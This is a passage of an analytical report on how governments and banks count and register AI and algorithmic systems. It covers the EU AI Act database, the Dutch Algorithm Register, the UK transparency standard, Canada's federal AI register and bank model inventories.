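The second deletion matters more. Providers still have to name the condition they rely on, so a reader can learn, for example, that a company considers its recruitment tool's work preparatory, but not why. US agencies have to disclose less, since they can label a system "not high-impact" without giving any reason. The provider must also document its full assessment before the system goes on sale, and national authorities can ask to see it, but the public cannot.

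For exempt systems in policing and migration, even the authorities will see less, because entries in the restricted section do not include the condition. Article 49 still requires providers of such systems to supply item 9 of the form, which the amendment deleted. The error does little harm, but it suggests that the legislators did not check every cross-reference.

### Whether the duty to register already applies

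The amendment also postponed the high-risk rules, moving the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The main reason was that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one of the standards by October 2026, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

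The legislators did not say whether the duty to register moved too. Article 113 sets 2 August 2026 as the general date for the Act to apply, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, an unofficial copy of the amended text, shows the exceptions. The exception for high-risk AI covers Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the technical requirements and the obligations of providers and deployers. The exceptions do not include Article 49, which contains the duty to register and is in Section 5 of the same chapter, or Article 71, which creates the database and is in Chapter VIII.

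Under the Act's wording, the duty to register has applied since 2 August 2026. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 49* gives that date, and *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of technology regulation, says the duty "formally remains applicable". But there is nowhere to register. In *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*, Henning (2026) reported for the news site Euractiv that the Commission would not set up the database until the second half of 2027, though companies might still, on paper, have had to register by August 2026.

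Other provisions make it unclear what a provider would have to register before December 2027. Article 49 applies to "high-risk" systems, but the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in Section 1, which is not yet in force. The registration form also requires a copy of the provider's declaration that the system meets the Act's requirements. Those requirements are in Section 2, which is not in force either, so a provider could not truthfully complete the form today.

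Under the transitional rule in Article 111(2), as amended, the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before "the date of application of Chapter III" only if their designs later change significantly. Chapter III has several dates of application, but the sensible one for Annex III systems is 2 December 2027, when the high-risk rules begin. On that reading, a credit-scoring system that went on sale in October 2026 would for now be exempt from everything in the Act except its prohibitions, so it would not have to be registered.

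The transitional rule refers only to high-risk systems, so it does not cover exempt ones. Oddly, the clearest remaining case for a duty to register today concerns the systems their providers consider least risky. Even that case is weak, because a provider cannot reach a conclusion under Article 6(3) until that article is in force.

The enforcement rules support the same conclusion. Under the Act, providers can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching the duties listed in Article 16, which include registration, and Article 16 is in Section 3. The amendment gives the AI Office, the Commission's AI supervisor, a broader power to fine breaches of any applicable provision, but only for certain systems, mainly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those within the largest online platforms.

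Article 49 is formally in force, but in practice providers very probably have no duty to register until 2 December 2027. The legislators seem to have overlooked Section 5 when they postponed the other three sections, since nothing in the amendment's preamble explains why companies should register systems more than a year before the rules for them begin. If the Commission keeps to its plan, the database will open at most a few months before 2 December 2027.

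### Systems already on the market

The transitional rule will affect the database's total for years. A high-risk system on the market before 2 December 2027 can stay there unregistered as long as its design does not change significantly. A provider that has lawfully sold one unit by then can also keep selling others of the same type and model without new obligations. A company that sells its credit score to one bank in November 2027 could sell the same score to fifty more banks in 2029, and none of those copies would appear in the database.

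Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* quotes Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, who warned that the later dates create an incentive to put the riskier systems on the market early, because those have the most obligations. It also quotes Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, who feared that some companies would rush to sell before the deadline. A company gains more if it rarely redesigns its product. A scorecard can run unchanged for years, while a system built on a fast-changing language model may lose the protection with its next major version. The rule therefore favours the older and simpler tools that paragraph 42 may also leave out.

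Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the systems' design has not changed. Many long-established systems for benefits, schools and policing will probably enter the database only then, and the police systems will go into the restricted section. A jump in the total that summer would come largely from the deadline, much as NASA's return to full reporting raised the US total in 2025.

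## The Dutch algorithm register and the audit that counted separately

The Netherlands keeps a public register of government algorithms, whether or not they count as AI. It had 1,450 entries in June 2026. In 2024 the national audit office asked central government bodies about their AI and listed 433 systems, of which 22 were in the register. Most of that gap comes from different rules about what belongs on each list, but some comes from public bodies that had not yet registered their systems.

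### Why the register covers algorithms

The government introduced the register after the childcare benefits scandal. According to Dutch News' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024), algorithms were central to identifying people as potential fraudsters, and the authorities wrongly accused thousands.

Dutch officials use the term "risk selection" when a program picks out cases for staff to check. The program may use a score learned from old cases or a list of warning signs that an official wrote, and either can lead to a false accusation against a family. A register limited to AI would leave out programs that use the official's list.

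The national Algorithm Register opened in December 2022 and includes many tools with hand-written rules. The health inspectorate, for example, uses a decision tree of such rules to choose which new care providers to look at first, and the register lists it as an "impactful algorithm". Some cities also keep their own registers. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines one city's entry for Avola, a program that applies the written rules of welfare law to help caseworkers decide who is eligible. The city labels Avola high-risk. A US federal agency could probably leave both tools off its inventory, because people wrote all the rules.

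### What public bodies have to file

The interior ministry's filing rules, *Algoritmeregister Publicatiestandaard* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2024), sort entries into three categories. Category A covers high-risk AI systems as defined in the EU AI Act. Category B covers "impactful" algorithms, including risk-selection tools. Category C covers any other algorithm that a body has reason to publish.

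Each entry in the register covers one algorithm at one organisation. If forty municipalities buy the same parking software, the register gains forty entries. The ministry makes these entries easier to fill in by handing out templates from suppliers. Organisations may also list algorithms that are still in development or already retired, but they don't have to.

When the ministry issued these rules in November 2024, no law required anyone to register, so it could only encourage bodies to answer every question. An entry needs little more than a name, a short description, the organisation, a status, a category and a contact. If a body skips certain other questions, such as how it manages risks, the website shows the field as not filled in. The government has since consulted on a legal duty to publish. The data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, favours compulsory registration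 that focuses on riskier algorithms and starts with a deadline for registering them.

### Who has registered

The Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) shows 1,450 entries on 5 June 2026, up from 1,034 in July 2025, and 513 affiliated organisations. It lists 41 high-risk AI systems, 653 impactful algorithms and 757 others, which add up to one more than the total. Over half the entries are therefore in the least important category, and the total can keep rising while impactful algorithms remain unregistered.

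Cities have the longest lists. Amsterdam, which started its own register with three systems in 2020, has 69 entries, followed by Utrecht with 45 and The Hague with 43. About 195 of the 342 municipalities have published something. This is an improvement, since Peljto and colleagues report that an earlier study by Nieuwenhuizen found that more than half had registered nothing. Another 89 or so have joined the register without publishing, and the rest have not joined. Only two of the 25 regional public health services have published.

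A municipality's size is a poor guide to how many entries it has in the register. Asten, a small municipality in Brabant, has 13, while 's-Hertogenbosch, the provincial capital, has one. The capital surely uses more software than that, so the difference mostly reflects how much each has filed.

### The Court of Audit's survey

The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) summarises its survey in English in *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) and explains the method in the full report, *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024). The auditors chose 70 bodies, including ministries, the police and benefit agencies, for their effect on citizens and businesses. Each had to fill in a questionnaire for every AI system it used, was trying out, or had tried out in the past five years. All 70 replied, though three ministries answered together, so the results cover 69 respondents. The auditors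 also interviewed 11 of the bodies.

The survey left out military and national security systems, and staff use of tools such as ChatGPT on personal accounts. The auditors took their definition of AI from Article 3(1) of the AI Act but read it as covering only systems that learn from data. Their example of an algorithm that is not AI was a program that follows rules set out in law to decide who gets a benefit. The auditors did not check whether the survey answers were correct or complete.

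Of the 69 respondents, 40 used AI, 15 were only experimenting and 14 had no experience with it. Most of those 40 had no more than three systems in operation. The police had 23, and the Employee Insurance Agency (UWV), which pays unemployment benefits, had 10.

Of the 287 AI systems in the survey that were in use or on trial, organisations said 81 had no risk assessment and did not know whether another 74 had one. Together these make up 54%, so the survey's best-known finding, that more than half of the AI systems had no risk assessment, is slightly overstated. Some organisations explained that a trial was at too early a stage to assess. Where assessments existed, most concerned privacy, and some were quick scans. A third of the systems that organisations themselves considered high-risk had no assessment.

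Organisations also estimated each system's risk class under the AI Act, putting 155 in the lowest class and 30 in the high-risk class. Three organisations with software for comparing fingerprints each put it in a different class. The auditors noted that different uses could explain this, since the Act classifies uses, but they also warned that organisations have an incentive to choose a low class to avoid the strict requirements. State Secretary Szabó, the junior minister for digital affairs, rejected that concern in answers published by the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2025). He pointed to future supervisors, who could penalise a wrong classification. That is a weak safeguard for now, because the EU has since postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027.

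### Why only 22 of the 433 were in the register

The 5% figure compares two lists with different scopes. The register had no obligation to hold most of what the auditors counted:

| Status in the survey | Systems | Place in the register |
|---|---|---|
| Running experiment | 167 | Optional while in development |
| Ended | 141 | Optional |
| In use | 120 | Expected if high-risk or impactful |
| Unknown | 5 | Depends on the status |

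Even among the 120 systems in use, many had little to do with the public. The auditors could identify the purpose of 421 systems, about a third of which directly affected citizens or businesses. If the same share held for the systems in use, around 40 would have belonged in the register, and its 22 entries would have covered at most a little over half of them. This estimate is rough, but it is far above 5%.

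UWV's case shows how the two lists can differ without anyone failing to report. In the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2024), a set of written answers to members of parliament, the government explained that three of the agency's ten systems were AI features in office software such as Jira and Trello, which the agency had since stopped using. Most of its other internal tools were similar, including AI components of the security program Microsoft Defender. All four AI applications that UWV used to serve its clients were in the register.

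The auditors' list had its own inconsistencies. A parliamentary committee asked why the report did not mention optical character recognition, which the OECD uses as an example of a technology that people stopped regarding as AI. The state secretary replied that the survey was a self-assessment done in a short time, and referred the committee to the auditors. He also said that most of the agriculture ministry's entries were experiments or early explorations, so the ministry used fewer systems than the report suggested. The list probably also missed some systems. One organisation told the auditors that suppliers increasingly build AI into ordinary software, so a body can acquire it without knowing.

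Different scopes explain only part of the gap. Organisations said that 30 systems in use or on trial were high-risk, so at least eight of those were missing from the register even if all 22 entries were high-risk. The survey also found 82 systems for inspection and enforcement, the field closest to the benefits scandal, and at least 60 of them were missing. Some of these systems had ended or were still on trial, so registering them was optional. Making registration optional for trials is a weakness, because a trial can affect people. UWV, for instance, was testing two tools that match job seekers' CVs to vacancies.

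The state secretary said it was hard to estimate what share of the required entries was missing. The Open State Foundation (2024), which campaigns for open government, put the share far higher than the survey suggests. It found that the register, two years after opening, held only 2% of the estimated number of impactful government algorithms. That figure depends on the accuracy of the estimated total, but the survey could not provide a comparable one because the auditors did not count algorithms with hand-written rules. The foundation also found that ministries had supplied 4% of the entries. The register can therefore have over a thousand entries, most of them from municipalities and other bodies, and still contain very little of central government's AI.

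IO+'s *Government’s increasing use of artificial intelligence* reports a third count, by the Dutch research organisation TNO, which found 266 AI applications at all levels of government, compared with 165 in 2021. Of the 266, 105 were in municipalities. The other 161 are well under half the number that 69 central bodies reported to the auditors.

### What happened after the audit

In 2023 the government told the Tweede Kamer that it did not know how many high-risk algorithms central government used, and that filling the register should provide the answer. Its policy was to publish all impactful AI systems by the end of 2025. In October 2024 members of parliament asked whether this was realistic. The state secretary replied in November, repeating only a narrower promise that ministries would register their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025.

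Parliament responded by asking every ministry for a plan that also covered impactful algorithms. *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025) reported 19 entries from the ministry's organisations. The Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat promised to publish all its impactful algorithms by 2026, but warned that its estimate of their number could change as it used more AI.

The Tax Administration gave one of the clearer accounts. It had identified 84 impactful algorithms and no high-risk AI systems. It had dealt with 39 of the 84, which resulted in 35 register entries because it grouped some together. The separate office that pays childcare benefits, where the scandal began, planned to finish in 2026, a year after the rest of the tax service.

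The register listed 41 high-risk systems in June 2026. That count can't be used to judge whether ministries kept their promise, because it also includes systems from municipalities and other bodies, and organisations decide for themselves which systems are high-risk.

### The German platforms

Germany has no national register. Peljto and colleagues examined the two main platforms that partly fill the gap, the Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten (MaKI, "marketplace of AI opportunities") and the Plattform Lernende Systeme (PLS, "learning systems platform"). They drew up checklists from a blueprint for a German register that the group AlgorithmWatch published in 2025, and marked each platform as meeting each item fully, partly or not at all. They worked from public pages and interviewed nobody, so they used a fourth mark for anything an outsider could not see.

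| | MaKI | PLS |
|---|---|---|
| What it lists | AI in public administration | AI projects in Germany, with a focus on research and industry |
| Who adds entries | Public bodies only | Entry form is open to view and accepts any text |
| Entries | 320 in May 2026, of which 115 active | 1,305 |
| Risk information | A basic class for some systems | None |
| Record of changes | Not visible to outsiders | Not visible to outsiders |

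MaKI is voluntary and had only 46 working applications when it opened in January 2025. Peljto and colleagues count 115 active systems and 205 that are planned or being phased out, which makes about 36% active, although they give the share as two thirds in a footnote. MaKI's fields for data protection assessments were empty for every system the researchers analysed. The federal criminal police and the federal police had no entries, despite credible reports that law enforcement uses AI.

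The researchers could not tell whether either platform keeps earlier versions of an entry or requires updates. The Dutch register is somewhat better on this point because it shows when a body last changed an entry, and its filing rules provide for an editing history. The size of a list is also a poor guide to public administration. Of the two German platforms, PLS has four times as many entries as MaKI, but it is mainly a showcase for innovation.

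### The unit of disclosure

Peljto and colleagues call what a register describes the "unit of disclosure". They draw on a 2021 thesis by Murad, who argued that the right unit is the whole process by which an authority reaches a decision with the help of algorithms, rather than the algorithm in a narrow technical sense. On that view, an entry for a welfare tool should also cover the caseworker who reads its output and how the applicant can appeal.

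The study of Avola gives this argument some support. The city's register entry describes the data, the legal basis and the caseworker's role. But when de Troya and colleagues had municipal staff, ombudsmen and civil society groups map the process around the tool, the mapping revealed hazards that the register alone could not have, such as a gradual decline in the tool's performance and applicants' inability to contest a wrong decision. Only eight people took part, so the result shows that such gaps exist but not how common they are.

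A register built on Murad's unit, like a list of automated decision systems, would avoid much of the dispute over what counts as AI. It would also change the totals. A city that uses a rule engine and a fraud score to decide the same benefit would file one entry instead of two, and tools such as Microsoft Defender, which support no decision about a citizen, would have no entry.

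## The United Kingdom and Canada: official lists beside independent ones

The United Kingdom's official list leaves out tools like Microsoft Defender because departments have to record only software that influences decisions about people or deals directly with the public. Canada's federal register, which opened in November 2025, is much broader and consists mostly of tools for government staff. Researchers in both countries had already compiled their own lists, which at first were far longer than anything the government had published. The British list had 55 tools in October 2023, and the Canadian one had 303 in April 2024. Around those dates, the British government had published seven records and the Canadian government had published 18 assessments.

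### Two tests for a British record

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is a format in which British public bodies describe an algorithmic tool for publication on the government's website. It dates from early 2022, and the government made it compulsory for departments on 6 February 2024. Detailed public rules on what departments had to record came ten months later, in the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024).

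The policy defines an algorithmic tool as any software or device that applies "complex algorithms" to a particular problem. The definition includes statistical modelling as well as AI, so both of Poretschkin's credit scorecards would probably qualify. The policy doesn't say what makes an algorithm complex, so a department could argue for or against including a short set of hand-written rules, like the Dutch health inspectorate's decision tree.

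Under the British test, a tool needs a record if it has "a significant influence on a decision-making process with public effect" or if it interacts directly with the public. A tool that only assists a decision, for example by scoring or sorting cases, can still have significant influence. The test is therefore wider than the American "principal basis" test, and it covers a fraud score that a caseworker considers along with other evidence.

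Because both tests depend on how a body uses a tool, the same technology can need a record in one office and not in another. The policy gives these examples:

| Technology | Needs a record | Does not need a record |
|---|---|---|
| Text recognition | Digitising paper application forms for a public service | Digitising handwritten documents for an archive |
| Facial recognition | Checking a passport applicant's face against one on file | Unlocking a work phone |
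| Language model | Summarising what the public said in a consultation | Summarising an internal meeting |
| Chatbot | Answering questions on a government website | Answering staff questions about IT |
| Statistical model | Adding patients to the list of people advised to shield from COVID-19 | Estimating total demand for a service |

The British rule makes it unnecessary to decide whether text recognition still counts as AI, because the rule depends on a program's effects on people. A program that reads some people's handwriting badly could lower their chances of getting a service.

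The examples for statistical models show that the standard covers decisions about particular people, organisations or groups, but not forecasts that inform general policy. Yet a poor forecast of flood risk could affect many more people than a poor chatbot.

Departments must publish a record once a tool reaches the pilot stage, and update the record if they retire the tool. Listing trials in the Dutch register is optional.

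### Who must publish, and what they may withhold

The duty to publish applies to ministerial and non-ministerial departments, and to arm's-length bodies that serve the public or routinely deal with it. The government started with 17 organisations, made up of most ministerial departments and HM Revenue and Customs, the tax authority. The Ministry of Defence is one of the 17, whereas the US inventory exempts the Department of Defense entirely. The duty does not apply to local councils or the police, though they may publish records voluntarily.

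The exemptions follow the Freedom of Information Act 2000. Officials are supposed to imagine that someone has requested a complete internal record of the tool, then publish what they would have released and remove or generalise the rest. For instance, they might describe a type of data instead of naming the source, so that fraudsters cannot work out how to avoid detection. Under the policy, officials may leave a tool out completely only if they would refuse even to confirm that it exists, which is expected to be rare.

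The policy also discourages departments from using commercial secrecy too freely, on the grounds that companies selling tools for decisions about the public "should be comfortable with this level of transparency".

### From seven records to 33

The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, surveyed government bodies about their use of AI. According to its report, *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024), 37% of the bodies that responded had deployed AI, in 74 use cases altogether. Horton (2024) reports in *AI not widely used in government* that the survey took place in autumn 2023 and covered 87 bodies. Bodies that had deployed AI typically had one or two uses, and 70% of all respondents were piloting or planning uses of AI.

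The official list had seven records when the auditors published their findings in March 2024, Computer Weekly reported. Only eight of 32 organisations said they were "always or usually compliant" with the standard. The auditors probably put this question only to bodies using AI, since 32 is 37% of 87.

Comparing seven records with 74 uses makes compliance look worse than it was. The 74 probably included internal tools, which do not need a record, and publishing records was not yet compulsory when the bodies answered the survey. But the standard was more than a year and a half old by then, and three quarters of the organisations that answered the question were not regularly following it.

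By January 2025 the list had grown to 33 records. The Committee of Public Accounts, which examines public spending for the House of Commons, still considered this too few, and concluded in *Use of AI in Government* (2025) that slow progress on transparency was jeopardising public trust. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which runs the standard, agreed that it should publish more records and said the pace had picked up. The committee asked it to report on departments' compliance within six months.

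The government accepted the recommendation in HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2025). The department aimed to publish a record by the end of 2025 for every tool within scope that government departments had identified by March 2025. This target did not cover arm's-length bodies or tools identified later. The reply did not give the number of tools already identified, so readers could not work out what share the 33 records covered.

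That share would in any case depend on how well departments had searched. The government asked each organisation to map its own tools, according to the Data in government blog's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). The Treasury reply describes one outside check, in which officials reviewing large digital spending proposals that involve AI now ask whether the department has complied with the standard. This should catch new purchases but will probably miss older tools that need no new money.

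In November 2025 the minister Ian Murray described the duty more strictly than the official guidance does. He told Parliament that all departments and arm's-length bodies had been obliged to comply since February 2024, according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025). The guidance, *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS*, says that a body must publish a record "or show how you plan to publish" one, so a body can comply for a time without adding anything to the list.

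### The tools that only the Public Law Project listed

The Public Law Project, a legal charity, started its own list in February 2023. *The Tracking Automated Government register* (2023) describes 41 tools at the launch and 55 by October. At the launch, only six tools in current use had been explained under the official standard.

The charity designed its register partly for people who want to challenge a decision. Entries explain how a tool works and which factors it relies on, as far as researchers know. They also note when a tool may discriminate, and when the public body has not assessed its effects on data protection or equality.

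Several kinds of tool could appear on the charity's list but not on the official one. The largest permanent gap is in policing. The charity covers police forces, including London's Metropolitan Police, but forces do not have to publish under the standard because they are operationally independent of the government. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* to an information request counts only two police records, one for DARAT, a tool from the Hampshire and Thames Valley forces, and one for West Midlands Police's exploratory analysis of sexual convictions. The charity also lists tools from several local councils, which have no duty to publish either.

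The gap for central government should be temporary. The charity's list includes tools at the Home Office, the Department for Work and Pensions and the Ministry of Justice. None of these departments had to publish anything in 2023, but all three were in the first group to which the duty applied. However, the duty covers only tools in current use, so a department that dropped a tool before 2024 never has to explain it, even if decisions the tool influenced still affect people.

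Ariane Adam, the charity's legal director, said in 2023 that the government had chosen "secrecy by default". Under the 2024 policy, transparency "should be our default position". Departments must now follow that principle, but the requirement does not cover policing, one of the areas that most concerned the charity.

### How Canada assembled its register

*Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, 2025) announced a list of more than 400 systems from 42 institutions. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) puts the exact number at 409.

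Canada's register is an early version, released for public comment. According to the Government of Canada (2025), officials compiled it from existing impact assessments, access-to-information requests, answers to questions in Parliament, a list of government services, and descriptions of the personal data that departments hold. Departments then checked the result. Some entries are incomplete because officials had gathered the information at different times for different purposes.

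The description does not define AI. It says only that the register covers AI systems that "are or have been in use", and that some institutions chose to add pilots and proof-of-concept projects, which test whether an idea works. The register leaves out AI inside low-risk commercial products, such as virtual assistants and spell checkers.

The exclusion of commercial products is open to interpretation. Das and colleagues mention entries for two commercial products, GitHub Copilot, which writes computer code, and DeepL Pro, which translates text. A US agency would normally report everyday code-writing in the separate file of common tasks. A Canadian official could argue that both products belong on the list because staff use them as AI tools in their own right, whereas a spell checker is a small part of a word processor.

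About 44% of the systems (roughly 180) are in development and 39% (roughly 160) are in production. The largest group in the register is therefore not yet in regular use, even though the register's description focuses on systems in use and treats pilots as extras. The US list has a similar share of entries in pre-deployment, 41%, but US agencies have to report them. In Canada, two departments with the same number of experiments could differ by dozens of entries if only one volunteered its experiments for the list.

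Coverage is also uneven. The register includes 42 of Canada's more than 200 federal departments and agencies. A handful of these, including the national statistics office, the National Research Council and the school that trains public servants, supplied most of the entries. An institution may be missing because it has no AI or because no question in Parliament had covered its use of AI.

### 18 assessments, 303 tools and 409 systems

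Canada already had a narrower official list. Since 2019 the Directive on Automated Decision-Making has required federal agencies to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for automated decision systems, and the government publishes the results. As of April 2024, 18 assessments had been published, according to *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows*, a Canadian Press report on CTV News.

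The same report described a much longer list by Joanna Redden, a researcher at Western University in Ontario. She had spent two years searching news reports, documents tabled in Parliament and replies to access-to-information requests. Her register, also called Tracking Automated Government, like the British one, had 303 tools, 95% of them at federal agencies.

| List | Date | Total | What it counts |
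|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Impact Assessments | April 2024 | 18 | Published assessments of automated decision systems |
| Redden's register | April 2024 | 303 | Tools and projects that outsiders could document |
| Federal AI Register | November 2025 | 409 | Systems, including many in development |

The Treasury Board explained that the directive applies to AI with a direct impact on individuals or businesses, and that many federal uses have no such impact. For example, no appeal procedure is needed when the food inspection agency uses AI to search online sightings for invasive species, or when the fisheries department uses it to find marine mammals in aerial photographs.

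The explanation accounts for some of the difference, but we can't tell how much from the published totals. To find out, someone would have to sort the 303 tools by their effect on people and then look for missing assessments. Das and colleagues cite a finding that only 4% of the 303 had a public assessment. That is about 12 tools, fewer than the 18 assessments, so Redden's register probably lacked some systems that the government had disclosed.

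Her register also included projects that had ended or never gone into use. National Defence had tested AI in hiring through a programme that ended in March 2021. The public health agency had dropped a project that searched social media for warning signs of suicide. Redden said her sources often didn't show when an agency had introduced a system or whether it was still running. The figure of 303 is therefore a poor estimate of how many tools were in operation at the time, but it is good evidence of how many projects the government had never described in one place.

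Redden and the government both drew on parliamentary documents and access-to-information material, so their lists may share many entries. About 15 of her 303 tools could not be in the federal register because they belonged to bodies outside the federal government. Others could be missing because institutions did not have to report their pilots.

Agencies may also refuse to discuss a tool. The Canada Border Services Agency told Parliament in January 2023 that it was developing an algorithm to detect guns in X-rays of mail. When reporters asked about it a year later, the agency declined to give an update, saying that disclosing details of its targeting and enforcement methods could make them ineffective.

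In Western News' *Proposed AI legislation* (2024), Redden and other Canadian researchers cited her count of 303 applications as a reason to object to the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. The bill, which the government was then promoting, would have imposed duties on "high-impact" systems but would mostly not have applied to government. It has since stalled, which leaves Treasury Board directives as the main rules for federal AI.

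### What the Canadian entries say about human judgment

Das and colleagues read the descriptions of all 409 systems to see how the register describes the people who work with them. They used a framework called ADMAPS, which divides the use of algorithms in government into three parts: the algorithm, the administrative process around it, and the discretion of staff. Each part has its own headings, such as training, professional expertise and degree of uncertainty.

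The first author labelled recurring themes in the entries under these headings, then revised the labels with the other three researchers, settling disagreements by discussion. The team also recorded what entries left out. It did not calculate how often two people working separately would have chosen the same label, so the findings depend more on the group's shared judgment than they would have with that check.

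About 86% of the systems are for government employees. Many entries describe the system as an assistant to a trained official, who makes the decision. But according to Das and colleagues, the entries seldom explain how officials check the output, what training they get or what they should do when the system is wrong.

The most serious example is SSAName3, a border agency tool that searches for names across several datasets and helps flag high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register. The entry includes almost no information about how officers review the tool's matches, so a reader cannot tell whether officers may ignore a flag or whether it automatically leads to a search.

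The paper identifies three ways in which entries treat uncertainty. Some acknowledge it by calling a system a pilot or an experiment, as several entries for legal research software do. Others stress reliability. The entry for a program that checks identity documents for social insurance numbers describes it as working "when certain criteria are met", but gives little attention to poor photographs and new kinds of forgery. A third group doesn't mention uncertainty, even for tasks such as classifying and summarising, where mistakes are normal. The paper gives no number of entries for each group, so it doesn't show how common each one is.

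Much of the information about human oversight and training is missing from the entries because the register has no fields for it. The law scholar Teresa Scassa lists the register's 23 data fields, which include French and English versions of the same questions, in *Canada's proposed AI Register*. She suggests adding the point at which a person reviews the output, and links to any published impact assessment. Departments can hardly be blamed for leaving out information they weren't asked for, and its absence is not evidence that officers lack training.

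### A register without a definition

Das and colleagues would reply that the choice of questions is itself the problem. They describe registers as instruments of "ontological design", meaning that registers help determine what people recognise as AI and what they can hold someone responsible for. In their view, Canada's register emphasises chatbots and other generative tools, measures success by efficiency, and gives less prominence to older scoring and sorting software.

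Their main example is Chinook, a tool the immigration department uses in processing applications for visas, study permits and work permits. Researchers and lawyers have raised concerns about it for years, but no entry in the register has that name. The department may have left it out, listed it under another name, or seen no reason to list it because it doesn't regard Chinook as AI. In any of these cases, an applicant who searches the register for Chinook after a refusal won't find it.

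The claim about generative AI is weaker. Terms for language technology and generative AI are the most common in the register's descriptions of what systems can do, but departments have adopted many such tools since 2022, so a list that perfectly reflected their software might look much the same.

Canada's register has no written definition of what counts, so officials deciding whether a sorting program belongs in it can only compare the program with the 409 systems already listed. If most of those are chatbots and document tools, officials could easily conclude that a plain scoring formula does not belong.

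Canada may correct some of these faults in a second version of its register. The government set a deadline of the end of 2026 for that version, but work on it had not started in December 2025. It held a public consultation from January to March 2026 and promised a report on the responses for that autumn, according to its *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*. The government has committed to a register that describes how each model was trained, what data it uses, and what measures are in place for quality, accountability, bias and privacy. The commitment does not cover which software counts as AI.

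## Banks and other companies: inventories of models

Banks kept lists of their mathematical models years before any government listed its AI. In 2011, US supervisors described what such a list should contain. In April 2026 they narrowed their definition of a model and excluded generative AI, while the British and Canadian definitions are broad enough to include at least some generative AI. An international bank can therefore count a different number of models in each country. Its engineers may also keep a separate list that counts versions of software.

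### What counts as a model at a bank

For 15 years, US banks used the definition of a model in the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers call SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, developed the guidance with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The guidance defines a model as a quantitative method that applies theories and techniques from statistics, economics, finance or mathematics, along with assumptions, to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". The supervisors wanted to prevent losses from wrong or misused estimates, and a program could count as a model whether or not it had learned from data.

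A logistic regression that predicts whether a borrower will repay is clearly a model under this definition, because it applies a statistical theory and produces a probability. Both of Poretschkin's credit scorecards therefore count, regardless of who drew the income brackets or whether the European Commission meant to exclude regression from the AI Act. The definition also covers methods that rely on expert judgment, as long as the output is quantitative, so it could include a score whose points experienced staff chose by hand, which most definitions of AI would leave out.

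A spreadsheet can be a model too. The OCC (2011) guidance warned that spreadsheets and similar tools that staff build to generate estimates are "particularly prone to model risk". A formula that forecasts next year's loan losses from the unemployment rate would belong in the inventory, but one that adds up a branch's expenses would not, because it doesn't estimate anything.

A chatbot that a bank buys to answer customers' questions probably falls outside the 2011 definition of a model, because its output is text. A bank could argue the opposite, since a language model calculates the probability of each possible next word, but customers see only the words. Buying the chatbot rather than building it makes no difference, because supervisors expected banks to apply the same principles to a vendor's credit score as to their own. In a footnote, the Federal Reserve recommended "a rigorous control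 process" for qualitative methods outside the definition. Banks therefore had reason to check a chatbot, but they were not instructed to include it in their inventories.

### One entry for each validation

Under the 2011 guidance, banks were expected to keep an inventory of models that were in use, under development or recently retired. Each line of business could have its own list, but someone had to maintain one for the whole firm. According to the OCC, an entry should cover the model's purpose, any restrictions on its use, its inputs and outputs, the people responsible for it and the dates of past and planned validations. In a validation, people who mostly did not build the model check that it works as intended. The OCC also suggested recording which other models feed into each one. For example, a credit score may feed a forecast of loan losses, so that an error in the score spreads to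 the forecast.

Any variation of a model "that warrants a separate validation" counted as a separate model, with a cross-reference to the others. Suppose a bank uses one credit score for both mortgages and car loans. If validators can test it once for both, it is one entry, but if the two groups of borrowers differ so much that each needs its own test, it is two. This way of counting has a practical purpose that many government registers lack, because each entry represents a check that someone has to do. Its weakness is that a bank with lax validation standards will also have a shorter list.

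Under the guidance, each bank's internal auditors were also supposed to assess whether the inventory was accurate and complete. California's inventory of automated decision systems has no such check. But banks keep their lists for managers and supervisors, so outsiders can't compare the totals. Slides titled *Model Risk Management for Today and Tomorrow* (2025) describe a central inventory tool that helps a bank find duplicate and outdated models and schedule its reviews.

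### The narrower American definition of 2026

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve issued it jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits. The text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, limits the term "model" to a "complex" quantitative method and drops mathematical theories from the list of what such a method may apply. The table sets both American versions beside the British rules:

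| | United States, 2011 | United States, 2026 | United Kingdom, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Quantitative | Quantitative | Quantitative or qualitative |
| Spreadsheets | Count if they produce estimates | Simple arithmetic excluded | Count if they apply a theory to produce estimates |
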